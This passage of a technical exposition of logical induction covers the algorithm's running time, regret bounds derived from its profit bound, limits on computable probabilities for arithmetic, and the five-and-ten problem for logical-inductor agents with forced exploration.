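
The remaining difficulty is that k is a position on a list of all programs. There are 2^1,000 programs of 1,000 bits, so if the list is in order of length, most of them come after position 2^999. The limit on a typical trader's gain is more than 2 to the power 2^999 with the original weights, and more than 2^1,998 even with the new ones. Such a trader would also have to wait until day 2^999 to place its first order. Listing useful traders first would help, but that would require already knowing which traders were useful.

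### Running time and convergence

MarketMaker's search takes a lot of computation even for a small market. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices to try. Budgeter works through truth tables to find the plausible worlds, and a truth table doubles in size with each additional basic sentence. TradingFirm adds another trader each day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use.

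Garrabrant et al. do not give a figure for LIA's running time. It depends heavily on the orders in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker lists the rational numbers, and the paper's definitions leave both orders open. For logical inductors in general, they expect a trade-off between the time needed to compute day n's prices and how quickly prices converge. They leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

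"Logical Induction" proves one limit on convergence, which applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can represent all computable functions, such as Peano arithmetic. No computable function f(φ, ε) can correctly give, for every theorem φ and every positive ε, a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε.

If such a function existed, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem. It would run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for a whole number m and a day later than f(φ, 1/m) on which φ costs at most 1 − 1/m. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, another theorem shows that its price converges to something below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. The program would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, which no program can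 do.

This is consistent with the constant bound on profit. A trader who buys a theorem has no guaranteed gain until the proof reaches the database, and no computable function of the theorem limits how long that takes.

Two results imply that no logical inductor over such a theory can compute all its prices in polynomial time. The first is that if an efficient program lists a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. The second is the earlier result that the price of the sentence about its own price approaches 50 cents. If an efficient program could compute the prices, it could also check each day whether this sentence was true, and list the sentence or its negation, whichever was a theorem. The sentence's price would then have to get close to $1 or $0, which contradicts the second result.

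One reconstruction of the algorithm avoids the search by using a hypothetical device called a bounded reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about how likely a randomized program is to output 1, even if that program consults the oracle itself. In this version, the market is a probability distribution over whole worlds. To draw a world from it, the algorithm usually picks a program and a budget at random, gets a condition from the program that the true world should satisfy, and then draws from the market's own distribution restricted to that condition. The oracle can resolve the circularity in this definition.

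A trader in this version spreads $1 over the possible worlds and receives T/P, where T is the amount it put on the true world and P is the market's probability for that world. A Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by the same ratio each day, but here the daily results are added instead. The reconstruction makes the link to Bayesian prediction clearer, but it needs an oracle that no ordinary computer has. When the reconstruction appeared, it was also only conjectured to have all the known properties of logical inductors.

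### Whether the criterion is too strong

One objection to logical induction is that no practical algorithm could nearly satisfy its criterion. Many ideal methods are useful because methods that need less computation approximate them with a known error. It is hard to see what an approximation of logical induction could leave out. A trader far down the list may have a tiny weight, but if its profits grow without limit, so do its weighted profits. An algorithm that permanently ignores that trader may therefore fail the criterion.

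The objection also points to some odd consequences, as with the claims that the nth binary digit of π is a 1. Someone who hasn't computed the nth digit would reasonably give the nth claim a probability of one half. But a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader can bet on the correct answer every day. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n must therefore approach the claim's truth value as n grows. The earlier result about digits of π avoids this problem because it concerns digits too far out for any efficient trader to compute.

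This example is less damaging than it seems, because anyone with enough time to run the trader's program could also compute the digit, and LIA has more time than any of its traders. A reasoner who has done the calculation can reasonably be nearly certain of the digit. The more serious part of the objection is that having to cover every polynomial forces a logical inductor to do ever more work on calculations that may interest no one.

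A proposed remedy is to require safety only from simple traders, for instance those with low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output). TradingFirm would then list traders in order of complexity. A limit of 20 bits would leave about two million programs, and if they had equal weights, the same profit bound would apply to all of them for any given budget.

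However, the remedy doesn't remove the π example, because a very short program can compute the digits of π. It also doesn't change MarketMaker's search, since even a few traders can place orders on many sentences. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the list would have to use the length of the programs as written.

Limiting the traders' running time deals with the π example more directly, because traders that cannot compute the digits in time cannot force the prices to reflect them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method works for other classes of traders, such as those that run in time proportional to n or n². They expect stricter limits to give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The resulting market would lose some of the properties that follow from the full criterion, but the three subroutines would work in the same way.

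If TradingFirm includes only the first 1,000 traders, LIA's profit bound still holds for each of them, by the same proof. The traders left out may be able to exploit the market, much as an experts algorithm has no guarantee relative to an expert not on its list.

### Limits on computable inductive logics

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute consistent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic. Such a program would be a simpler alternative to the market. The paper starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computation.

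The weakest set of axioms that Mercier and colleagues consider has only two rules. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1, and if two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities to any precision. Another program could then go through all sentences in order and mark each as true or false, always choosing a mark that keeps the probability of the whole list above zero. The marks would form a computable, consistent and complete set of answers to all questions of arithmetic, which contradicts Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, so no program can compute such probabilities. Mercier and colleagues show that this is also impossible for a program that only approaches each probability from below, or only from above.

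Probabilities that satisfy the two rules can still be limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each probability without ever indicating how close the current guess is. To construct an example, one starts with the theorems of Peano arithmetic, goes through all sentences in order, and accepts each one unless it contradicts what one has already accepted, in which case one accepts its negation. Accepted sentences have probability 1 and all others have probability 0. Averaging several such assignments gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

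The theorems of Mercier and colleagues help explain the form logical induction takes, though they do not discuss it. LIA's prices are computable each day, so they never satisfy both rules. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limits of the prices do satisfy both. These limits are therefore limit computable, but no program can compute them.

Mercier and colleagues call limit computability "wholly unsatisfying" because it guarantees nothing at any finite time. They ask for a middle ground, a computable probability function that learns logical relationships without knowing all theorems from the start. LIA is at least a candidate. Part of their complaint applies to it because its convergence has no computable rate, but its profit bound holds on every day, even if the constants make the bound useless in practice.

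They also show why an attractive axiom proposed by the logician Haim Gaifman must be dropped. Under this axiom, the probability of a general claim, such as "every number has property A", equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Adding the axiom to even the two weak rules forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one probability 0. By Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so it isn't even limit computable.

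A logical inductor therefore cannot satisfy Gaifman's axiom in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. Running the program on any one input proves the claim for that input, and a logical inductor learns to price the nth such claim close to $1 by day n, long before the run has finished. The claim about all inputs has no proof, so its price converges to something below $1, even though every instance eventually reaches the database.

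## From bounded profit to regret bounds

LIA limits each trader's profit, but this does not directly limit the errors in the prices. If the hundredth trader on the list has a budget of $1, its profit can approach $3 × 2¹⁰¹. At a steady 10 cents a day, it could keep buying underpriced claims for more than 10³¹ days before reaching that limit. A trader that reinvests its winnings reaches the limit exponentially faster, so the prices must improve much sooner. This argument gives regret bounds of the usual kind when the answers arrive promptly. For claims with late answers, Garrabrant and colleagues prove several other guarantees, none of which has a rate.

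### Reinvesting the winnings

Suppose that one new claim comes up each day and that the database settles it before the next day's trading. Let pₜ be the price of the claim on day t, and let yₜ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A test of the prices gives each claim a weight wₜ between −1 and 1. An efficient program must produce the weights, which may depend continuously on the prices, like the features in defensive forecasting. The total weighted error is

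G = w₁(y₁ − p₁) + … + w_T(y_T − p_T).

If every weight is 1, G is the number of true claims minus the sum of the prices. If the weights select only prices near 30 cents, G tests calibration at those prices.

A trader can turn such an error into money. It starts with $1 and buys e × wₜ shares for each dollar it has, where e is at most 1/2 and a negative number means selling. Each claim then multiplies its wealth by 1 + e wₜ(yₜ − pₜ). Since ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² for every x from −1/2 up,

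ln(wealth after T rounds) ≥ eG − e²T.

If the trader's wealth never exceeds C, then G is at most (ln C)/e + eT. Setting e = √(ln C / T) gives

G ≤ 2√(T ln C).

This choice of e is at most 1/2 when T ≥ 4 ln C. For smaller T, the bound exceeds T, so it holds trivially. A trader with the opposite weights gives a bound in the other direction.

The trader can't lose more than its dollar, so LIA's profit bound applies with a budget of $1. For the hundredth trader, C is about 3 × 2¹⁰¹ and ln C is about 71.1. Over a million rounds, G is therefore at most 16,865, or about 0.017 per round. If all the weights are 1, the average price is at most 1.7 percentage points below the frequency of true claims. A defensive forecaster using only this test would keep the total error to 1,000. LIA's bound is about 17 times larger, but LIA also prevents every other efficient trader from exploiting it.

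Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this bound. It follows from their lemmas and the calculation above.

### Regret relative to a forecaster

The same method bounds the market's regret relative to any efficient forecaster. Let qₜ be the forecaster's probability for the claim on day t, strictly between 0 and 1. A Kelly bettor with these beliefs buys (q − p)/(p(1 − p)) shares for each dollar it has. As in the Kelly market, the logarithm of its wealth equals the market's total log loss minus the forecaster's. The market's regret in log loss over any number of rounds is therefore at most ln C, which is about 71 for the hundredth trader.

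This works only while the prices stay away from 0 and 1. A trader's formula may divide only by numbers that are at least 1, and p(1 − p) is smaller than that. For prices from 1 to 99 cents, the trader can get the right stake by writing 1/(p(1 − p)) as

(1/0.0099) × 1/max(1, p(1 − p)/0.0099).

At more extreme prices this formula gives a smaller stake than the Kelly rule, so the trader's wealth no longer matches the difference in log loss. No formula could remove the restriction entirely, because LIA sometimes posts a price of exactly zero, as on the first day of the earlier pricing example, and the log loss is then infinite if the claim is true.

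Squared loss avoids this difficulty. Let the trader buy q − p shares for each dollar it has, so that it never loses more than a quarter of its wealth on one claim. The earlier bound of 2 ln N for experts, from Wu and colleagues, relies on the fact that exp(−(p − y)²/2) is a concave function of the forecast p. A concave function lies below its tangents, so

exp(−(q − y)²/2) ≤ exp(−(p − y)²/2) × [1 + (q − p)(y − p)].

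The expression in square brackets is the factor by which the claim multiplies the trader's wealth. Multiplying these factors over all rounds and taking logarithms shows that the market's regret in squared loss is at most 2 ln C, or about 142. In this bound, C takes the place of the number of experts.

These inequalities hold in a small example. Suppose the market prices 100 claims at 50 cents each, the forecaster gives each a 60% probability, and 60 of them turn out true. All three traders buy the claims, but in different amounts.

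| Trader | Shares bought per dollar of wealth | Final wealth from $1 | Minimum from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction, e = 0.05 | 0.05 | $1.60 | $1.28 |
| Squared-loss trader | 0.1 | $2.40 | $1.65 |
| Kelly bettor | 0.4 | $7.49 | $7.49 |

If claims of this kind kept appearing at the same price, the Kelly bettor would reach the limit for the hundredth trader after about 3,500 of them, so LIA must change its prices before then.

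Other logical inductors also have a limit C for each of these traders, because a trader who risks only $1 and whose wealth has no upper limit would exploit the market. If answers arrive promptly, the regret in squared loss relative to any efficient forecaster therefore stays bounded. The no-regret property is weaker, since it only requires regret to grow more slowly than T. But C depends on the market as well as the forecaster, and the criterion alone gives no way to calculate it.

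### The trader's place and the time horizon

With LIA's original weights, ln C is about 0.69 times k, the trader's place on the list. The bound on G is therefore vacuous for about the first 2.8 × k rounds, and k is enormous for most long programs.

Taking the logarithm makes even an enormous C manageable, so the long wait is the bigger problem. TradingFirm could shorten the wait by admitting all programs of up to n bits on day n. Suppose a program of ℓ bits, including its time limit, has weight 2^(−ℓ)/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)), and its budgets keep the weights 1/(b(b + 1)(b + 2)). For a program of 1,000 bits with a budget of $1, ln C is then about 709, and the error over a million rounds is at most 0.053 per round. The trader enters by day 1,000, but on that day TradingFirm has to run about 2^1,001 programs, so the guarantee is reasonable only with unlimited computing power.

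The best e also depends on the number of rounds. With a fixed e, the bound on the average error approaches e, so the trader tuned for a million rounds never guarantees an error below about 0.008. To avoid choosing the number of rounds in advance, a trader can split its dollar into accounts, with 50 cents in an account that uses e = 1/2, 25 cents in one that uses e = 1/4, and so on. The account with e = 2⁻ʲ starts with 2⁻ʲ dollars, which has the effect of adding j ln 2 to ln C. If this trader is also hundredth on the list, its account with e = 1/128 limits G to about 17,500 after a million rounds, only 4% more than before. The squared-loss trader doesn't need separate accounts because it has no parameter to tune.

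All these bounds require prompt answers, for two reasons. The trader's stake depends on its wealth, which depends on the earlier answers, so an efficient program must be able to compute those answers. The database must also contain them, because otherwise the trader's winning bets still count as losses in some plausible worlds, and Budgeter may stop it from trading.

If answers come late, the trader can bet on one claim, wait for the answer, and then bet again. The bounds still hold for the claims it bets on, but T is now the number of settled bets instead of the number of days. For the hundredth trader, the bound on G becomes informative after about 284 bets. If a bet made on day n is settled on day 10n, the trader reaches that point around day 10²⁸⁴.

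### Theorems priced before their proofs

The first guarantee for late answers is the earlier result that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If an efficient program lists a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1. The program only has to write the theorems down, and their proofs may be extremely long. If the program lists refutable sentences instead, the price approaches $0.

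The earlier result about the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 is an example, because each claim about its output takes little time to write down. The market's prices may still not indicate which output will appear. A further theorem shows that the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly $1, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying or selling all three together.

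To prove provability induction, suppose the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader buys one such share, waits for the database to contain the theorem, and then buys another. It makes at least 10 cents each time and never has more than $1 at risk, so it exploits the market. Reading the database may take too long for an efficient trader, so the trader spends only n steps on each check and treats a claim as unsettled until a check succeeds. This may delay its next purchase, but every theorem eventually passes a check.

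For LIA, we can also estimate how often the trader can do this. If it invests all its wealth each time, with a budget of $2 so that Budgeter doesn't cut it off, each completed purchase multiplies its wealth by at least 1/0.9. The hundredth trader can therefore complete only about 680 purchases at 90 cents or less. This limit resembles the halving algorithm's mistake bound, with the trader corresponding to the perfect expert.

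The halving algorithm's bound covers every mistake, while the limit of 680 covers only purchases that the trader makes one after another. While the trader waits for a proof, the market may underprice any number of other theorems. If the proof for a purchase on day n always arrives on day 10n, 680 purchases take until about day 10⁶⁸⁰. The theorem allows any delay, including faster-growing ones that make the wait even longer.

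Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns the right probabilities "in a timely manner" if the price of φₙ on day n approaches the right value as n grows. For every margin ε there must be a day N after which the error stays below ε, but N can be arbitrarily large, so the definition gives no rate of convergence. For example, if φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is an efficient list of theorems, so is φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, …, and the price on day n of the sentence numbered n² also approaches $1 as n grows. Prices may take far longer to reach a given accuracy on the second list, but the market still assigns the right probabilities to both lists in a timely manner.

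### Digits that nobody can compute in time

For some sequences of claims, no efficient program can list which are true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim, for each n, that the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of powers of fixed height. In its usual two-argument form, Ack(3, 3) is 61, while Ack(4, 4) is 3 less than a tower of seven 2s. The fourth claim is easy to write down, but no physical computer could work out the digit.

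The relevant theorem uses weightings to pick out parts of a list of claims. A weighting gives each claim a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. An efficient program produces the weights, which may depend continuously on the market's prices. A list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true claims approaches p for every such weighting. If the axioms settle every claim on an efficient list and the list is pseudorandom with frequency p, then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches p. This gives the earlier price of 10 cents for claims about the digits of π, assuming those claims are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10.

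The proof again uses a trader who waits for answers. Suppose the price falls below p − ε infinitely often. The trader buys at those prices but never holds more than one unsettled share in total. The numbers of shares it buys are themselves a weighting, so a fraction of about p of these shares eventually pay $1. After enough days, its holdings in every plausible world are worth at least

−1 + (ε/4) × (number of shares bought so far).

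The −1 accounts for the unsettled share. The value grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. The weightings must be allowed to depend on prices because the trader's purchases depend on them.

The price approaches 10 cents even though nobody will see more than a few of the digits in any realistic time. The proof assumes only that each answer arrives eventually, so it gives no rate of convergence. The nearest result in online learning is the theorem about EvOp, which assumes that one of the forecasters on EvOp's list is optimal. The result here instead assumes that the sequence of claims looks random to every efficient weighting.

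### Good prices with a bad record

The opening section's sequence groups sentences into blocks of 1, 10, 100, …, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "clusters". Every sentence in block m claims that the Ack(m, m)th digit of π is even, so the claims within a block are correlated, and their answers arrive late. The late answers make the prices look badly biased, even when 50 cents is the sensible price for each sentence.

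The bias after n claims is the weighted average of price minus truth:

B(n) = [w₁(p₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − yₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Garrabrant and colleagues' recurring unbiasedness theorem applies to any efficient list of claims that the axioms settle, with any weighting of the kind just described. It guarantees that zero is a limit point of B(n), so for every margin ε the bias is smaller than ε infinitely often. If B(n) converges, it therefore converges to zero, but otherwise the theorem doesn't limit how large the bias becomes between those times.

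Suppose the first four blocks of clusters are false, true, false and true, and every price is 50 cents. After 111 sentences, only 10 are true, so with equal weights the bias is +0.41. The next 1,000 sentences are all true. The bias falls to zero after 91 of them, at sentence 202, and reaches −0.41 at the end of the block. Someone who checked only at the ends of blocks would see a large bias every time.

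A weighting can also select the claims that the market prices near a given value, in which case the theorem concerns calibration. Among claims priced near 80 cents, the fraction that are true must be near 80% if it converges. If it does not converge, it must still come back near 80% infinitely often. Unbiasedness covers more than calibration because the weights may depend on other features of the claims. Underpricing in one group of claims cannot make up for overpricing in another if an efficient program can tell the groups apart.

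Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that the prices for clusters approach 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict. They do so by restricting the weightings in the definition of pseudorandomness. Given a function f that sends each day n to a later day f(n), a weighting is patient if there is a fixed limit on the total weight it places between any day n and day f(n). For clusters, f(n) = 10n is suitable because every block lies between its first day n and day 10n. A patient weighting therefore gives each block only a limited total weight, however long the block is. If the parities of the digits behave like coin tosses, the frequency of true claims under a patient weighting approaches one half. The theorem requires this only for patient weightings, so it covers clusters.

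The bias itself must converge to zero if the answer to each claim with positive weight arrives before the next such claim. Garrabrant and colleagues call this unbiasedness from feedback. Let f now be an increasing function with f(n) > n, computable in time polynomial in its output. Suppose the weighting gives positive weight only to claims numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a program can compute the answer to claim f(n) in time at most proportional to f(n + 1). Then B(n) converges to zero. Unlike the calculation with reinvested winnings, the theorem doesn't require the database to contain the answer by the time of claim f(n + 1), but it gives no rate of convergence.

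For clusters, this condition leaves very few claims that the theorem covers. Suppose a weighting picks one sentence from the fourth block, which runs from day 112 to day 1,111. Known methods need at least about N steps to find the Nth digit of π, so the next sentence with any weight cannot come until roughly day Ack(4, 4). Almost all the claims in between are outside the theorem's scope.

### Predicting data that the axioms leave open

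A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to ordinary data. We can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language that the axioms don't mention, so no proof settles them. Each symbol can stand for one bit of data. For example, the bits 0, 1, 1 correspond to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃".

The standard for comparison is a universal semimeasure, M, from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. A semimeasure gives each finite string of bits a weight, such that the weights of its two continuations add up to no more than its own. M is universal because, for every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, M is at least a positive constant times that semimeasure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit of a logical inductor's prices, P∞, dominates M. There is a constant c > 0 such that for every finite string σ,

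P∞(σ) ≥ c × M(σ).

Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of P∞ on any data, of any length, exceeds that of M by at most ln(1/c). Since M has the same kind of bound relative to every computable forecaster, P∞ has at most constant regret relative to each of them.

The constant depends on the forecaster, and no single constant works for all of them. Wu and colleagues explain this using data compression, where log-loss regret is the extra length of a code compared with the best code in hindsight. For a broad class of sources with m possible symbols, the extra length grows like ((m − 1)/2) ln T. For a coin of unknown bias, this is (1/2) ln T, or about 6.9 after a million tosses. Specifying the bias to within 1/√T takes about (1/2) log₂ T bits, and each bit adds ln 2 to the regret, which gives the same growth.

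Garrabrant and colleagues show that no constant multiple of M is at least as large as the limit prices P∞ on every string. This is because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while M gives that set probability zero. If M gave it positive probability, a random program would produce such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible.

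But this result concerns limits that no program can compute, and the prices on any given day may be far from them. As data come in, one can condition each day's prices on the bits seen so far. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms if an efficient program lists the bits. The conditional prices then keep all the long-run guarantees, again without a rate.

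### The guarantees side by side

In the table, C is the limit on a trader's wealth, which depends on the trader. N is the number of experts, w is a starting share of wealth or weight, and M√T is the bound from defensive forecasting, where M is the greatest length of the list of features. The first three rows are the bounds derived for LIA, and the others are theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues that hold for every logical inductor.

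| Guarantee | Rate | Feedback needed | Comparison class | Nearest result in online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weighted errors | 2√(T ln C) in total | Each answer before the next bet | Efficient tests | Defensive forecasting: M√T, prompt answers, a chosen list of tests |
| Low regret in squared loss | 2 ln C in total | Each answer before the next bet | Efficient forecasters | Exponential weights: 2 ln N, prompt answers, N experts |
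| Low regret in log loss, for prices away from 0 and 1 | ln C in total | Each answer before the next bet | Efficient forecasters | Kelly market: ln(1/w), prompt answers, the market's traders |
| Provability induction | None | Each proof, at any time | Efficient lists of theorems | Halving algorithm: log₂ N mistakes, prompt answers, N experts with one perfect |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | None | Each answer, at any time | Efficient weightings | EvOp: an extremely weak bound, late answers, a list with an optimal forecaster |
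| Recurring unbiasedness | None, and the bias may keep returning | Each answer, at any time | Efficient weightings | Calibration under continuous tests: average error of order 1/√T, prompt answers |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | None, but the bias goes to zero | Each answer computable before the next weighted claim | Efficient weightings on sparse lists | Several copies of an algorithm: √((d + 1)(T/2) ln N), delay of d rounds, N experts |
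| Domination of the universal semimeasure | Constant log-loss regret, for limit prices only | None | Computable forecasters | Bayesian mixture: ln(1/w), prompt answers, a countable list |

### Coherence and self-trust

Regret compares forecasts with outcomes, so a regret bound does not restrict probabilities for claims that are never resolved. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a property that does restrict them, limit coherence, which means that the prices converge to a probability distribution over all worlds consistent with the axioms.

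The coherence comes from traders who correct inconsistent prices without predicting which sentences are true. Suppose the database rules out φ and ψ both being true, and "φ or ψ" costs at least 10 cents less than φ and ψ together. A trader buys a share of "φ or ψ" and sells one share each of φ and ψ. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps at least 10 cents.

Because the trade has no risk, the trader can double its stake every time the opportunity comes up. After J such days it has gained at least 0.1 × (2ᴶ − 1) dollars. If the trader is hundredth on the list, LIA's profit bound allows at most 105 such days after it enters the market. Unlike the other traders, this one never waits for an answer, so slow proofs cannot allow more mistakes beyond those 105 days. The same argument works for any fixed relation between prices that the database has already established.

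Self-trust concerns a market's probabilities for claims about its own later prices. An experts algorithm makes no such forecasts, so its regret bounds have no counterpart to this property. Let f(n) again be a day later than n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between the price of φₙ on day n and the market's day-n expectation of its price on day f(n) tends to zero as n grows. The market therefore does not keep pricing a sentence at 40 cents while expecting its price to rise to 60.

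*Logical Induction* also proves a conditional version. Roughly, the market's probability for φₙ, conditioned on the price of φₙ on a later day f(n) being above 95 cents, is at least 95%. The condition has to take effect gradually around 95 cents, because the result can fail with a sharp threshold. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. Given a price of 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so its conditional probability should be near zero, but the theorem with a sharp threshold at 50 cents would require at least one half. A gradual threshold also gives some weight to prices too close to 50 cents for the market to predict which side they will fall on, and the theorem holds.

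## Choosing actions with a logical inductor

The simplest agent built on a logical inductor uses the market's prices to estimate the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this agent can choose the worse of two actions forever, even though no efficient trader can exploit its market. This can happen because forecasts improve when bets settle, and bets about an action settle only if the agent takes it.

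### Betting on "if the agent takes the ten"

Suppose each day the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. The agent is a program that reads the day's prices, so "the agent takes the $10 bill today" is a claim about a computation, and the market can price it like any other claim. To compare the two actions, the agent needs the probability of a reward given an action. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of φ given ψ in the usual way, as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ.

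Traders can bet on this ratio using ordinary shares. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs 10 cents and "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" costs 1 cent. The probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the ten, is then 10%. A trader who thinks this is too low buys one share of the second claim and sells a tenth of a share of the first, at no net cost. If the agent takes the ten, the trader makes 90 cents if the agent gets $10 and loses 10 cents if it gets nothing. If the agent takes the five, both claims are false and the trader neither gains nor loses money.

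### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose a trader with most of the money in the market bets that the ten is worthless. The agent takes the five, so this trader's bets about the ten lapse, as do all the bets against them. The same thing happens the next day. The trader's bets about the reward for taking the five are accurate, so it never loses money. Garrabrant uses a trader like this to show that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the five forever.

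In the Kelly market, a single trial can be enough to correct the mistake. Suppose one trader has 90% of the wealth and assigns a 2% probability to getting $10 if the agent takes the ten. Another trader has the remaining 10% and assigns it a 98% probability. The price is the wealth-weighted average, 11.6%, so the ten seems to be worth $1.16 and the agent takes the five. If the agent took the ten once, the second trader's share of the wealth would rise to 84%, and the estimate for the ten would rise to $8.31. If the agent never takes the ten, neither trader's wealth changes.

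The market still has to predict the agent's behaviour well. If the agent always takes the five, a trader who sells one share of "the agent takes the ten" each day keeps the full price every time. The prices must therefore have a finite sum, like 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars. But the agent uses only the ratio of two such prices, and the ratio can stay wrong while both prices go to zero.

The forecasts in this example can have almost no regret, because they are correct about everything that happens. The agent's regret relative to always taking the ten is $5 a day, or $5,000 after 1,000 days. The regret bounds for prices do not prevent this, because they cover only claims that settle.

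The example depends on what the database contains. If it already contains "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10", a market whose prices are fully consistent with the proved sentences must value the ten correctly. A logical inductor's prices need not be fully consistent with them on any given day, and in harder problems the agent can't prove the payoffs in time and has to learn them from experience. According to a comment on Garrabrant's post, an agent with an oracle for provability would not need to be forced to try the ten, so this obstacle may come from approximating such an agent.

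### Proofs and improbable actions

The problem is older than logical induction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version in which the agent uses proofs instead of prices. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets y dollars". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

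Let S be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If S has a proof and the agent finds it, the agent takes the five. The first half of S is then true because the five pays $5. The second half is true because its condition is false, and logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and this can be proved from the agent's own axioms. By Löb's theorem, any sentence with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof of S and takes the five.

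*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a related difficulty for an agent that uses probabilities. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of a reward given that action is 0/0. The paper suggests that a theory of logical uncertainty might help. Logical induction helps to the extent that the price of an untaken action can stay above zero, which keeps the ratio defined.

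The ratio may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, so it expects the right path to end badly. If the agent goes left for this reason, its choice doesn't depend on what the paths are like.

### What forced exploration buys

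Bandit algorithms, which receive only the reward of the action taken, have the same problem. Suppose one slot machine always pays 50 cents and another pays $1 on 80% of pulls. If the second machine pays nothing the first time, a gambler who always chooses the machine with the better average so far never goes back to it.

The usual remedy is to take every action occasionally. When the learner takes an action, it records the observed reward divided by q, the probability it had of choosing that action. In all other rounds, it records zero for that action. If q is 0.1 and the reward is $1, it records $10 in a tenth of the rounds, which gives the correct average of $1. Exponential weights can use these estimates in place of the missing rewards. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the bandit algorithm Exp4 achieves no-regret relative to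 a set of experts, provided its random draws are independent of the decision problem.

Garrabrant describes a similar remedy for logical inductors that doesn't need a source of randomness. The agent takes any action whose price is below a threshold ε, and compares expected rewards only if neither price is that low. As long as the ten looks worse, the sentence "the agent takes the ten" is true exactly when its price is below ε, so its price stays near ε, like the price of the earlier sentence about its own price. The agent takes the ten on about a fraction ε of days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.

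Bets about the ten now settle, so market prices come to reflect what taking the ten pays. Garrabrant concludes that the agent takes the ten almost all the time. More precisely, the fraction of days so far on which it took the five keeps returning to about ε or less.

LIA's profit bound gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Suppose the market values the ten at $5 or less on days when the agent explores, and the hundredth trader on the list bets all its money against that value. Each trial at least doubles the trader's money, so with a budget of $2 it can win at most 103 times. If ε is 1%, the market must raise its estimate above $5 within about 10,300 days of the trader's entry.

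Exploration also has a continuing cost. Suppose the agent needs only one trial to learn the value of the ten, and explores with probability ε each day. The first trial takes 1/ε days on average, and each day of waiting costs $5. After that, the agent takes the five on a fraction ε of days, again losing $5 each time. Over T days, the expected loss is about

5/ε + 5εT,

which is smallest when ε = 1/√T. For 10,000 days, the best ε is 1% and the loss is about $1,000, out of a possible $100,000.

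The trials must also be unpredictable. If the agent explored on every hundredth day, a trader could bet that the ten pays well on those days and badly on all others. The trials would never disprove the false part of this bet, because it concerns days when the agent doesn't explore.

### When a trial differs from a habit

Garrabrant warns that even rare exploration can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If one action causes permanent ruin and the agent has a 1% chance of trying it at each decision, its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is about 1 in 23,000.

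Exploring less and less often does not resolve this. Suppose the agent tries an action with probability 1/4 the first time, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. It has a 50% chance of never trying the action. This is good if the action is ruinous, but if the action is taking the ten, the agent may never learn its value. If the probabilities fall slowly enough that the agent is certain to try every good action eventually, it is also certain to try every ruinous one.

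Random trials can also mislead an agent about a policy when others can predict what the agent will do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not notice a theft that happens only as a rare random trial, and that theft may be profitable, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

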